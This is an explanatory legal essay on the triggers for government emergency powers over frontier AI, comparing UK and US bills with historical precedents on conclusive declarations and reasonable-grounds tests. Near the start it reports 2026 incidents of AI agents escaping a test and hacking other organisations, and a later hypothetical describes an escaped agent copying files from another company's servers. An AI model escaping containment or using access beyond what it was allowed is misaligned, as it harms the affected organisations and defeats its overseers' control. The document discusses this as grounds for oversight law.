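# Legal triggers for emergency powers over frontier AI development

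## What an emergency trigger is, and which AI proposals contain one

An emergency power is a legal authority that a government may use only when a stated condition, called the trigger, holds. Legislatures have long written such powers for wars, epidemics and natural disasters. In 2026, members of the British Parliament and the U.S. Congress proposed them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the few companies that train them. Under these proposals, an official could issue an emergency order, which is a binding instruction to a developer or data centre to limit, suspend or shut down a model or an activity.

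A run of incidents gave the proposals much of their urgency. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human supervision) broke out of a test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, and Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed incidents of their own. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, advised developers not to release a system if they cannot adequately control its risks. Turning that advice into an order would require a legal power. An emergency power needs a trigger, which specifies what must be true before a government can order work to stop and who must be satisfied that it is true.

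### The six elements of an emergency power

An emergency power has six elements: the triggering condition, the person who decides, the standard of belief required, the measures allowed, the duration and the review. Most public argument about AI "kill switches" concerns the measures, but the other five elements determine whether anyone can use them.

The triggering condition can be an event or a threat. An incident trigger requires that a listed kind of event has already happened. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the official must find that a "covered incident" has occurred. A risk trigger requires only the threat of a sufficiently grave harm, such as the "imminent catastrophic risk" in the FRONTIER Act, another House bill. Some texts combine the two. UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), amendment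 NC12, requires both an existing compromise of computer systems and a catastrophic risk arising from it.

Summaries often lose this distinction. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which sounds like a risk trigger, but the bill requires a past incident. The meaning of "catastrophic" also varies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, puts the usual threshold in American state bills at more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. One category of covered incident in the AI Kill Switch Act starts at 10 deaths or $100 million, and NC12 contains no figure.

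All three proposals give the decision to a senior member of the government: the Secretary of Homeland Security under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Commerce under the FRONTIER Act, and the Secretary of State under NC12. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult two colleagues first, but would not need their consent. The argument for this arrangement is that a politician answers to voters or to Parliament. The objection is that a trigger only permits an order, so a government that doubts the danger can leave the power unused. The president can dismiss either of the American secretaries, and in mid-September 2026 President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", as reported in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

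The standard of belief sets how sure the official must be, and on what basis. The least demanding standard is the conclusive declaration, where the statute or the courts treat the government's statement that an emergency exists as settling the matter. A reasonable-grounds test, which NC12 uses, is more demanding because the official must actually hold the required belief and have an objective basis for it that a court can examine. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary instead "determines" that an incident has occurred. Such a determination is a formal finding, open to review unless the law provides otherwise, but the bill does not specify how strong the evidence must be.

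TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that a large organisation runs thousands of connected models and services, and that shutting them all down to stop one agent could do more damage than the agent. This objection counts against NC12, whose central power is to direct the shutdown of an AI system or a whole data centre, but it counts less against the AI Kill Switch Act, under which an order must be proportionate to the incident and might only suspend a single account. The article also argues that no shutdown power would have prevented the incidents of 2026, which came from misconfigured networks and poorly drawn boundaries. That is probably right about the first escape in any series, but it leaves open whether such a power could limit the second.

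Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor NC12 sets an end date for an order. With a time limit, such as thirty days, the official would have to justify renewing the order, whereas without one the developer has to persuade someone to lift it. NC12 would also require a data centre to complete a post-mortem process before resuming operations.

The last element is review, which lets a developer contest the order. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court in Washington. The order would stay in force during reconsideration.

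### Judicial review and deference

In judicial review, a court examines whether an official acted within the law. It does not decide afresh whether an AI model is dangerous. Suppose a minister orders a data centre to close after a developer reports an escaped agent, and the operator sues. The court will check whether the statute gave the minister this power, whether she considered the condition it sets, whether she had information that could support her conclusion, and whether she followed the required procedure. If she fails on any of these points, the court can cancel the order, though she may be free to make it again on better grounds. Otherwise the order stands, even if the judge would have waited longer before acting.

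In a full appeal, by contrast, the court can replace the official's decision with its own. One part of NC12 resembles this. An operator facing enforcement action for disobeying the rules could apply to the High Court, which could confirm, vary or cancel the requirements, add new ones, or award compensation.

Deference is the weight a court gives to the government's judgment. Judges defer most on national security, because ministers have intelligence and technical advice that courts lack and answer politically for mistakes. A court will usually defer more to a forecast of harm than to an official's reading of a statute, because interpreting statutes is the court's job.

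The choice of trigger affects the strength of judicial review even when two statutes have identical provisions on appeals. With an incident trigger, the court can examine a past event through logs, messages and witnesses. A risk trigger requires it to review a prediction, and judges are likely to hesitate before replacing a security minister's prediction with their own. Delay weakens review further under either trigger, because a developer that wins its case two months after a shutdown cannot recover the lost time.

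### Training, internal use and release

An emergency order can target training, internal use or release, but the proposals often don't clearly distinguish between them. Training is the computation that produces a model, usually over weeks or months in a large data centre. Internal use is the company's own use of the resulting model, such as testing it, having it write code or running it as an agent in research. Release gives people outside the company access through an app or an interface for other software.

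An order that covers only released models does not restrict development. The company can withdraw the product, keep running the same model in its own laboratories and continue training the successor. Such an order also would not have addressed the incidents that prompted the proposals, because many of those incidents began during testing, before a product was being considered. Narayan's advice to developers had the same limit because it concerned release.

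The AI Kill Switch Act largely covers released models. It applies to companies that offer AI technology to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so it appears not to cover a model that a company keeps entirely to itself. The Act lists stopping inference (running a finished model to produce output), cutting off users and shutting the technology down. It does not list halting a training run, although the list is not exhaustive.

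An order under NC12 could affect AI systems that could not themselves trigger it. The emergency must stem from an AI system already available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, which excludes a model still in training. But once such an emergency exists, the minister could close a data centre, which would stop any training there. Only the FRONTIER Act, on WLRN's account of it, targets development directly, by allowing the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a company's AI development.

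Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, points out that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. British ministers can therefore restrict the use of models and the operation of data centres in Britain far more easily than they can stop a training run in Texas. The government argued along similar lines when it rejected a kill switch in the autumn, saying, in TechRadar's summary, that blocking access at home would not stop anyone from building or misusing a model elsewhere. The argument is sound when applied to development, but it is a weaker objection to protecting British hospitals and power stations from a system already running in them.

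### The texts as they stood in December 2026

The British texts are all amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security duties of essential services and their suppliers. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed NC12 in the House of Commons with cross-party sponsors, and Computer Weekly reported that ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, backed it. The Commons had not decided on it by 3 June 2026. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs debated new clauses to the bill on 16 June. By early September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones was proposing last-resort powers again in the House of Lords, which suggests that the Commons had not adopted them. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* describes his version as a power to shut down data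 centres and dangerous systems when national security is under threat. The government rejected his proposal.

Ministers then announced on 12 October that they would look at strengthening the bill against AI risks, including ways to identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). They tabled their own clause as an amendment on 19 October, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports. Smith, a critic, thinks the clause gives very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and to require tests, with sanctions for those who refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks it is too weak. On Miller's reading, the government could gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI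 agent, and companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister in the Commons for an example of what the clause would capture, he replied that he might have to write to her. Neither commentator describes a power to stop a model, so on both accounts an incident could trigger an investigation but not an emergency order.

The bill had not become law by the start of December. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take up the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

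Both US emergency-power bills date from July 2026. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July as H.R. 9917. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the FRONTIER Act with four others. In September, WLRN judged substantive action unlikely in the near term because the House was about to break until after the midterm elections. Both bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it enacts them first. There is little precedent in the states. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, and CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

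Other proposals need no trigger because they would apply at all times. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September for a permanent ban on "superintelligence", and Sobel planned an AI Security Bill with a similar aim, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. A draft bill by Anthropic, an outline of a SAFE AI Act, and recommendations made in California in November 2026 are still only proposals, and none of them yet gives an official any power.

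Existing law lets governments restrict some models. CSIS notes that on 12 June 2026 the U.S. government used an export-control directive to bar non-U.S. citizens from two Anthropic models. In the European Union, Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. TechRadar's contributor cites the Act as an example of continuous testing with no red button, which is a fair reading of Article 55 but overlooks Article 93.

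| Text | Jurisdiction | Status, December 2026 | Who decides | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC12 (Sobel) | UK | Commons amendment; undecided on 3 June 2026 | Secretary of State | Reasonable grounds to believe that an AI-related system compromise poses a catastrophic risk |
| Clement-Jones amendment | UK | Lords amendment; rejected by the government | Government | Threat to national security |
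| Government clause | UK | Tabled 19 October 2026; bill still before Parliament | Government | Incident caused by loss of oversight or control of an AI agent (information powers, no shutdown) |
| AI Kill Switch Act | US | House bill, introduced 23 July 2026 | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred |
| FRONTIER Act | US | House bill, introduced July 2026 | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk |
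| AI Act, Article 93 | EU | Law; applicable since 2 August 2026 | European Commission | Action is necessary and appropriate; for risk-mitigation measures, serious and substantiated concern of systemic risk |

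## Declarations that settle the question: conclusive triggers

When a government's declaration of an emergency is conclusive, a company cannot overturn the resulting order by proving that the government got its facts wrong. The company can still win on other grounds, and most litigation over such declarations has been about what those grounds are.

### Canada's War Measures Act

Canada's *War Measures Act* (1914) contains an unusually plain example. It became law on 22 August 1914, less than three weeks after Britain entered the First World War and brought Canada in with it. The Act gave its main powers to the Governor in Council, in practice the federal cabinet, which could use them only during "war, invasion, or insurrection, real or apprehended". "Apprehended" means feared, so the cabinet could use the powers before any of these had begun. In the AI proposals' terms, this was a risk trigger.

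Section 4 stopped the courts from deciding whether such an emergency existed. Once the cabinet issued a proclamation, that document was "conclusive evidence" of the war, invasion or insurrection. Ordinarily the opposing party can contradict an official's signed statement, but when evidence is conclusive, the judge must accept the fact and refuse to hear anything against it. The cabinet could also backdate the start of the emergency, which in law continued until the cabinet issued a second proclamation ending it.

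During the emergency, section 6 let the cabinet make any orders it deemed "necessary or advisable" for the country's security, defence, peace, order and welfare. The listed subjects included censorship, arrest, deportation, transport, manufacturing, and the control of property and its use. A clause that broad would cover a data centre even though it doesn't mention computers. The cabinet therefore decided both whether there was an emergency and, within very wide limits, what to do about it.

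A judge could still check whether the cabinet had actually issued a proclamation, whether its dates covered the events, and whether an order dealt with something section 6 allowed. The Act capped penalties at a $5,000 fine and five years in prison, and it sent disputes over compensation for seized property to a judge. These limits did little for suspected enemy aliens in custody, who could get neither bail nor a trial without the consent of the Minister of Justice. According to a history of the Act on vLex, a Mr Gray lost an early court challenge that he brought after a government order cancelled his exemption from military service and led to his arrest for failing to report.

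The clause was still law half a century later. *The October Crisis, 1970*, a Virtual Historian history lesson for Canadian schools, reproduces the later consolidated Act, whose section 2 has almost the same wording. In October 1970 the Front de libération du Québec, a militant separatist group, kidnapped a British diplomat and a Quebec minister. The cabinet proclaimed an apprehended insurrection on 16 October and made regulations that outlawed the group and allowed arrests without a warrant. The police detained several hundred people and released most of them without charge.

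Canadians have argued since 1970 about whether two kidnappings and a bombing campaign amounted to an apprehended insurrection. A detainee at the time could not usefully raise that question in court, because the proclamation under the War Measures Act was conclusive proof that one existed. He could still argue that the police had the wrong man or that his conduct fell outside the regulations. Canada replaced the Act in 1988 with the Emergencies Act, which uses a reasonable-grounds test.

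### Other routes to the same result

Malaysia and India put conclusive clauses in their constitutions. Under Article 150(8) of Malaysia's constitution, added in 1981, the king's satisfaction that a grave emergency exists is final and no court may question it. The article also bars challenges to the emergency ordinances, so it is considerably wider than Canada's clause, under which a judge had to accept the insurrection but could still ask whether the Act allowed a particular order.

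India adopted its conclusive clause during an emergency, to protect a declaration the government had already made. Indira Gandhi's government declared the emergency in June 1975, and weeks later the 38th Amendment made the president's satisfaction that an emergency existed "final and conclusive". Gandhi lost the 1977 election, and her successors removed the clause through the 44th Amendment. They also required the cabinet to give its advice in writing and replaced "internal disturbance", one of the grounds for an emergency, with the narrower "armed rebellion".

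In the United States, judges reached a similar result without such words in the statute. During the War of 1812, the governor of New York called out the state militia at the president's request, and a private named Jacob Mott refused to report. A court martial fined him $96. When a deputy marshal named Martin seized his goods to cover the fine, Mott sued to get them back. The militia act of 1795 allowed a call-up only if the country was invaded or in imminent danger of invasion, and Mott first objected that Martin had not alleged that the president had found either condition.

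The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the objection in *Martin v. Mott* (1827). Justice Story wrote that the president alone decided whether the emergency had arisen, and that his decision was "conclusive upon all other persons". Story relied partly on the military purpose of the power and partly on the interpretive rule that if a statute lets an official act on his own opinion of certain facts, he is the sole judge of them. Martin did not have to plead that an invasion threatened, because a jury could decide any fact set out in the pleadings, and the legality of the president's orders would then depend on its finding.

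Under Story's rule, small differences in drafting matter. If a statute applies "if an incident has occurred", a court can ask whether one did. But on Story's reading, the Secretary's opinion settles that question when the statute applies "if the Secretary is of the opinion that an incident has occurred". A modern court might well hesitate to extend a rule about military command to the regulation of software companies, but a drafter who wants courts to be able to review the trigger would be unwise to rely on that.

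A third route is to leave the condition undefined. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out how an American president declares a national emergency and how one ends, but it does not define "emergency". Although nothing in the Act makes a declaration conclusive, a declaration is hard to challenge because the Act gives courts no test for whether the facts amount to an emergency.

Other statutes attach powers to such a declaration, and some add their own conditions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad. When importers challenged the tariffs President Trump imposed under IEEPA, the government still argued that courts could not review his declaration of an emergency. Congress can end an emergency only by enacting a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto requires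 a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### Review of the measure

*Sterling v. Constantin* (1932) is the main American authority on what a court can examine once it has accepted that an emergency exists. The Texas Railroad Commission had limited how much oil producers in East Texas could pump. The producers sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the limits. Governor Ross Sterling, who had already declared martial law in the oil fields, then imposed limits by military order. He testified that if production rose above 400,000 barrels, something close to war would follow. The trial court looked at the evidence and found threats of violence, but no riot, insurrection or closure of the courts.

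In *Sterling v. Constantin*, the governor's lawyers cited *Martin v. Mott* for the point that the danger of abuse does not disprove a power. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted part of their argument. It held that a governor's decision that an emergency requires military help is conclusive, and that he has a "permitted range of honest judgment" about how to restore order. But his measures must be in good faith and directly related to ending the disorder, and judges decide whether he has exceeded the allowable limits. Shutting in oil wells whose owners were breaking no valid rule did not meet this standard. The Court also held that the producers did not have to wait until the emergency had passed to seek a remedy, and that a court could stop the order while it was in force.

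The Court was willing to assume that the governor could declare an insurrection, but it still relied on the trial court's findings about conditions in the oil fields when it decided that nothing there justified limiting production. A judge who must accept that an emergency exists can still ask what it consists of, because otherwise the judge cannot tell whether the order relates to it. By the same reasoning, a court could accept a declaration that an AI model is dangerous and still ask why the government had closed a data centre where the model was not running.

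*Sterling* is a limited precedent for AI companies. The producers relied on a constitutional right to use their property. The governor had also overridden a federal court that was already hearing their case, which plainly mattered a great deal to the justices. An AI developer challenging a cabinet secretary's order under an Act of Congress would have a weaker case.

In the tariff litigation, the court instead asked whether the statute allowed the measure at all. President Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits. He imposed duties of 25% on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10% on imports from all trading partners, and the total rate on most Chinese goods at one point reached 145%. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The statute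 lets the president "regulate" importation, and he argued that this includes taxing it. The majority answered that when Congress grants the power to tax, it does so expressly, and that none of the nine verbs in the relevant provision refers to raising revenue.

The holding is narrower than much commentary on emergency powers suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) describes it as a ruling that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The outcome did not depend on whether trade deficits are an emergency, or on whether a court may review that question. In a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, Chief Justice Roberts noted the government's claim that the declaration was unreviewable and used it to illustrate how much power the government was claiming.

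Those three justices also applied the "major questions" doctrine, under which a court will not read a vague statute as granting a power of vast economic or political significance. They saw no exception for emergency statutes. Justice Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result through ordinary interpretation and thought the doctrine unnecessary.

*Learning Resources* gives a developer only limited help, because much of the majority's reasoning depended on the special status of taxation, a power the U.S. Constitution gives to Congress. An order to stop training a model is a prohibition, and "prohibit" is one of the nine verbs in IEEPA. If Congress passed an AI statute that expressly allowed the suspension of training, the decision would barely help the developer. It would help more if an official tried to halt a whole industry's training based on a general word such as "regulate".

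### Conclusive certificates in Northern Ireland

Governments have also used conclusive statements in individual cases, and the European Court of Human Rights has been much less tolerant of these than American courts have been of declarations. Northern Ireland's Fair Employment Act of 1976 prohibited religious and political discrimination but exempted acts done to safeguard national security. A certificate signed by the Secretary of State, stating that an act had this purpose, was conclusive evidence that it did.

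The judgment in *Tinnelly v. United Kingdom* (1998), available on BAILII, concerned two such certificates. Tinnelly, a contracting firm, lost a contract at the Ballylumford power station when the electricity company refused it security clearance. The firm suspected the electricity company of giving in to sectarian pressure from the workforce. A judge in Belfast heard evidence about how the minister came to sign the certificate and criticised the electricity company for misleading the other parties over several years. He could examine bad faith and improper procedure, but he could not ask whether the firm was a security risk, and he had not seen all the documents.

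The McElduffs, who were joiners, lost a subcontract on a government site in the same way. Their only convictions were for minor motoring offences, and they suspected that the security forces had confused them with other people of the same name, as had happened before. In October 1991 the tribunal ordered the government department to disclose its documents and specify its security grounds. The following February the Secretary of State issued a certificate, which prevented the tribunal from finding in the McElduffs' favour, and they dropped the case rather than risk paying costs.

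The European Court of Human Rights found that both certificates had breached Article 6(1) of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair hearing before an independent tribunal in disputes over civil rights. It accepted that national security could justify restrictions on the hearing but held that the government's assertion alone could not replace a court's decision on the facts. British tribunals already had ways to protect secrets. After an earlier ruling by the European Union's court, they had begun to hear security evidence in private in sex discrimination cases. Parliament had also just created a system for immigration appeals in which a lawyer called a special advocate can see the secret evidence and assists the tribunal while the appellant is out of the room. The Court found violations over similar certificates in *Devlin v. the United Kingdom* (2001) and *Devenney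 v. the United Kingdom* (2002).

A British statute that made an AI declaration conclusive would therefore be open to challenge under Article 6 of the Convention, since an order to close a data centre affects the operator's property and contracts. However, *Tinnelly* was about certificates aimed at particular contractors, and a general declaration of emergency is arguably different, especially because Article 15 lets a state depart from Article 6 in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Even if the statute breached the Convention, British courts could not strike it down. They could declare it incompatible, but it would stay in force until Parliament changed it.

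### The case for conclusiveness, and the replies

Most of the modern case for conclusive declarations appears in Story's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Martin v. Mott*. He argued first that if soldiers stopped to weigh the evidence for an invasion, the enemy might succeed before anyone resisted. An AI agent that is breaking into other companies' systems, as agents did in the summer of 2026, leaves even less time. But the need for speed justifies only making people obey first and argue later. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, an order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered it. A legislature worried that a judge might suspend an order too early could prohibit interim injunctions for a few weeks and still let the court examine the emergency afterwards.

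Story also thought that the president's evidence might fall short of formal proof, or that producing it might reveal state secrets. Closed hearings and special advocates address much of the concern about secrecy. The concern about proof is stronger, because a prediction that a model will cause a disaster can be reasonable without being provable. A court can allow for this by applying a lower standard, asking whether the official had a sound basis for the prediction without deciding whether it was correct.

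AI also changes who holds the evidence. In 1814 the president had dispatches that Private Mott did not have. When a model misbehaves in a test, the developer has the logs, the model and the engineers who understand it, while the government may have only a short report that the developer wrote. A conclusive declaration would then keep the best available evidence out of court. The secrecy argument still applies when the warning comes from intelligence, such as a report that a foreign state is about to steal a model.

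Perhaps the most practical of Story's reasons is that people who must obey an order need certainty. If anyone could dispute the emergency, he argued, an officer who carried out the president's orders might have to prove in a civil suit that an invasion had really threatened. A data centre operator is in a similar position. It has contracts with hundreds of customers, can't check the minister's finding, and could face claims for damages if it switches off their machines under an order that a court later cancels. Parliament or Congress could solve this problem by protecting anyone who obeys an order in good faith, without putting the minister's finding beyond challenge.

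Story trusted the president's sense of duty, frequent elections and a watchful Congress to guard against abuse. These political safeguards are reasonable for an invasion, which voters can see for themselves, but weaker for a finding about an unreleased model's behaviour, where voters would have to take the word of either the government or the company.

### Error, pretext and missing evidence

The McElduffs may have lost the work because somebody confused them with other people, and no tribunal ever established whether that happened. Officials who assess AI models face harder questions than a person's identity, and they will sometimes get them wrong.

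Defenders of conclusive declarations can reply that judges also make mistakes, and that wrongly lifting a suspension could allow a catastrophe, while wrongly imposing one costs a company money, perhaps a great deal. This is a serious argument when the possible harm is very large. It supports deferring to the government, as courts already do, but it is a poor reason for refusing to look at the logs at all.

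An official may also declare an emergency as a pretext, knowing that none exists. Governor Sterling denied that he had issued his orders to affect the price of oil. Time's *Business* column reported that his action and the Oklahoma governor's had raised crude from about ten cents a barrel to more than a dollar. In *Learning Resources*, Roberts quoted an earlier justice's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". A government could use an AI emergency to punish a company that had criticised it, or to hold back a rival of a company it favoured.

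As *Tinnelly* shows, a court may still be able to cancel a conclusive statement made in bad faith. But bad faith is very hard to prove without the government's documents, and a conclusive clause lets the government argue that those documents are irrelevant. The judge in Belfast had doubts about the electricity company's conduct but could not resolve them.

The last objection is that making a finding final largely removes one reason for officials to prepare carefully before they sign. A government that expects to defend its finding in court has a reason to test the model, record the results and get a second opinion. Without that prospect, officials would still have to persuade colleagues, legislators and the press, and India's requirement of written cabinet advice shows that a legislature can demand a record without involving judges. But none of these audiences can order the production of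 documents and question witnesses as a court can. This may be the most important objection for AI, because few governments can yet evaluate the most advanced models well, and a power that never requires them to do so gives them little reason to learn.

On balance, the case for making emergency declarations conclusive is weak for AI. Narrower measures, such as orders that take effect at once, closed hearings and legal protection for those who comply, can provide each of the practical benefits.

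### A model clause

Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor NC12 makes the official's finding conclusive. The following clause is hypothetical and comes from no bill. It adapts the Canadian wording to a single model and sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at 100 deaths:

> If the Secretary declares that an AI model poses an imminent risk of causing 100 or more deaths, the declaration is conclusive evidence of that risk until the Secretary revokes it. While the declaration is in force, the Secretary may order any developer or data centre to suspend the training or operation of that model.

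Suppose an agent escapes from a developer's test and reaches another company's servers. The Secretary makes a declaration and orders the developer to suspend the model. The developer has logs showing that the agent copied some files, harmed nobody and stopped when an engineer revoked its password. The developer also has an independent assessment that puts the risk of any deaths close to zero. A court applying the clause would have to disregard this evidence when deciding whether the risk existed, and the order would stand.

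If the Secretary instead orders the developer to hand over a copy of the model or pay for the clean-up, a court could cancel the order without addressing the risk, because the clause allows only suspension. The justices did much the same with the tariffs.

Most disputes would probably fall between these examples, and many would depend on the meaning of the words "that model". Developers continually adjust their models and train new ones partly on the output of old ones. If the Secretary declares a risk from one version and the developer retrains it to remove the dangerous behaviour, a court would have to decide whether the declaration still covers it. The developer would argue that it doesn't, because it could not argue that the model was safe. The judge would hear much of the same technical evidence, but would use it to decide a question that has little to do with whether anyone is in danger.

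The clause also sets no end date for the declaration. Even if the danger passed, the declaration would remain conclusive until the Secretary revoked it, so the developer could not ask a court to find that the risk was over. American experience suggests that a time limit alone would achieve little. A US national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, yet dozens of emergencies under IEEPA remain in force, and the oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

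## Reasonable-grounds tests and what they require

Under a reasonable-grounds test, a court can consider evidence about whether there were grounds to declare an emergency, which it cannot do if the declaration is conclusive. If a minister suspends an AI model, for example, its developer can produce the logs and argue that nobody who had read them could have believed there was an emergency.

The official must actually hold the required belief, and there must be facts that could lead a sensible person to share it. A decision can fail on either part alone. A minister who suspends a model she thinks is harmless, in order to help a rival company, fails the first part even if the evidence against the model is alarming. A minister who is sincerely frightened by a rumour fails the second. Most disputes concern the second part, because officials rarely admit to disbelieving what they signed and courts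 can assess the evidence on file more easily than an official's state of mind.

### Between suspicion and proof

Reasonable grounds require less than the ordinary civil standard, the balance of probabilities, under which a claimant must show that a fact is more likely true than not. The leading Canadian authority is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Mugesera v. Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration)* (2005). Canada wanted to deport Léon Mugesera, a Rwandan politician, over a 1992 speech that incited the killing of Tutsi, and had to show reasonable grounds to believe he had committed a crime against humanity. According to ACLRC (2024), a civil liberties research centre in Alberta, a federal judge later summarised the standard from that case as more than mere suspicion but less than proof on the balance of probabilities. The belief must also have an objective basis in compelling and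 credible information.

If "more likely than not" means above 50%, an official can have reasonable grounds to believe something that is probably false. It is unclear how far below 50% the probability can be, and Canadian judges have described the standard in ways that don't quite match. In *Chiau v. Canada* (1998), excerpted in Alexi's *the standard of proof required to establish reasonable grounds*, the judge called it a "bona fide belief in a serious possibility based on credible evidence". ACLRC describes a judge who called it a standard of probability rather than possibility. A 30% chance would probably satisfy the first description but might fail the second. This difference matters more for predictions than for past events, because the evidence about a past crime often points strongly one way, while a forecast about an AI model may never exceed 30%.

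### How *Liversidge v. Anderson* emptied the words

In wartime Britain, the highest court interpreted the test as having no objective part. Regulation 18B, as quoted in Green's *in this country amid the clash of arms the laws are not* (2021), let the Home Secretary detain anyone he had "reasonable cause to believe" to be of hostile origin or associations. An earlier version had required only that he be "satisfied", which gave him absolute discretion, according to *Liversidge v. Anderson in Retrospect*. The government changed the wording after members of Parliament objected.

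Robert Liversidge, a detainee in Brixton Prison, sued the Home Secretary, John Anderson, and asked what the reasonable cause for his detention was. Anderson refused to say. In *Liversidge v Anderson* (1941), four of the five judges in the House of Lords upheld Anderson's refusal. They held that the minister needed only to believe that he had reasonable cause (Inner Temple, 2021). The Spectator (1941) reported that a belief held in good faith was therefore enough.

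A detainee could then win only by proving, without seeing the evidence, that the minister was lying about his own state of mind. This left him hardly better off than under a conclusive declaration. The majority reasoned that the information was secret, the country was in danger, and the minister answered to Parliament. Justice Story had given similar reasons in 1827.

Lord Atkin dissented, arguing that the regulation required the minister to have reasonable cause, so a court had to be able to ask whether the minister did. He compared this to a rule that applies when a man has a broken ankle, which does not apply merely because the man thinks he has one. *Lord Atkin's judgment in Liversidge v Anderson (1941)* (Quotable Liberal, 2011) reprints the passage in which he accused his colleagues of being "more executive-minded than the executive". The Lord Chancellor had asked Atkin to soften his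 speech before publication, but he had declined.

Kiefel (2017), then Chief Justice of Australia, notes that cases before *Liversidge* supported Lord Atkin's dissent by requiring a basis in fact for the belief, although academics were divided over the decision at the time. Later judges gradually came to agree with him. In *Nakkuda Ali v Jayaratne* (1951), the Privy Council, which heard appeals from British territories overseas, refused to treat *Liversidge* as a general rule about such words. Lord Reid called it a "very peculiar decision" in *Ridge v Baldwin* (1964), and Lord Diplock said openly in the *Rossminster* case (1980) that the majority had been wrong.

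A British court today would therefore expect a minister to have real grounds, but it is less certain how closely the court would examine them. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a post on a Canadian legal blog, observes that judges who admired Atkin's dissent still tended to defer to governments during the War on Terror. A court can accept his reading of the words and still require little evidence from the government.

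### The layered definitions in Canada's Emergencies Act

The first draft of Canada's Emergencies Act, which replaced the War Measures Act in 1988, let the Cabinet act if it was "of the opinion" that an emergency existed. Parliament changed this to require belief "on reasonable grounds" and changed similar wording in about 20 subsections. Perrin Beatty, the minister responsible, told a committee that the change would let people take the government to court if it declared an emergency frivolously. The Federal Court of Appeal relied on this history in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), which contains the fullest account of how the Act works.

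Under section 17, the Cabinet must believe on reasonable grounds that a "public order emergency" exists and makes special temporary measures necessary. Two further definitions limit what counts as such an emergency.

The emergency must arise from "threats to the security of Canada", a phrase the Act takes from the statute governing the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), the domestic intelligence agency. That statute lists four kinds of threat, including espionage and attempts to overthrow the government. The only kind relevant in 2022 was activity directed toward, or supporting, the threat or use of serious violence against people or property for a political, religious or ideological purpose.

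The threat must also be serious enough to amount to a "national emergency". This means an urgent, critical and temporary situation that seriously endangers Canadians' lives, health or safety and exceeds a province's capacity or authority to handle it. A serious threat to the country's sovereignty, security or territorial integrity can also qualify. In either case, the Act is a last resort, available only when no other law of Canada can deal with the situation effectively.

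The Cabinet must consult the affected provinces and give Parliament a written explanation within seven sitting days. An inquiry must follow.

### The 2022 declaration

In late January 2022, truckers and other opponents of COVID-19 rules drove to Ottawa and blocked the streets around Parliament. Others blocked border crossings. On 14 February the government declared a public order emergency, the first under the Act. It banned some public assemblies and required banks to freeze the accounts of people taking part in them. Banks froze about 257 accounts before the government ended the emergency on 23 February.

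The government's most serious evidence came from Coutts, a border crossing in Alberta. Police there had arrested 11 people, charged four of them with conspiracy to commit murder, and seized 14 firearms, body armour and a large supply of ammunition. In Ottawa, the city's police could not remove the roughly 500 vehicles still downtown. The government also pointed to extremists among the protesters, rising threats against public officials, and damage to trade.

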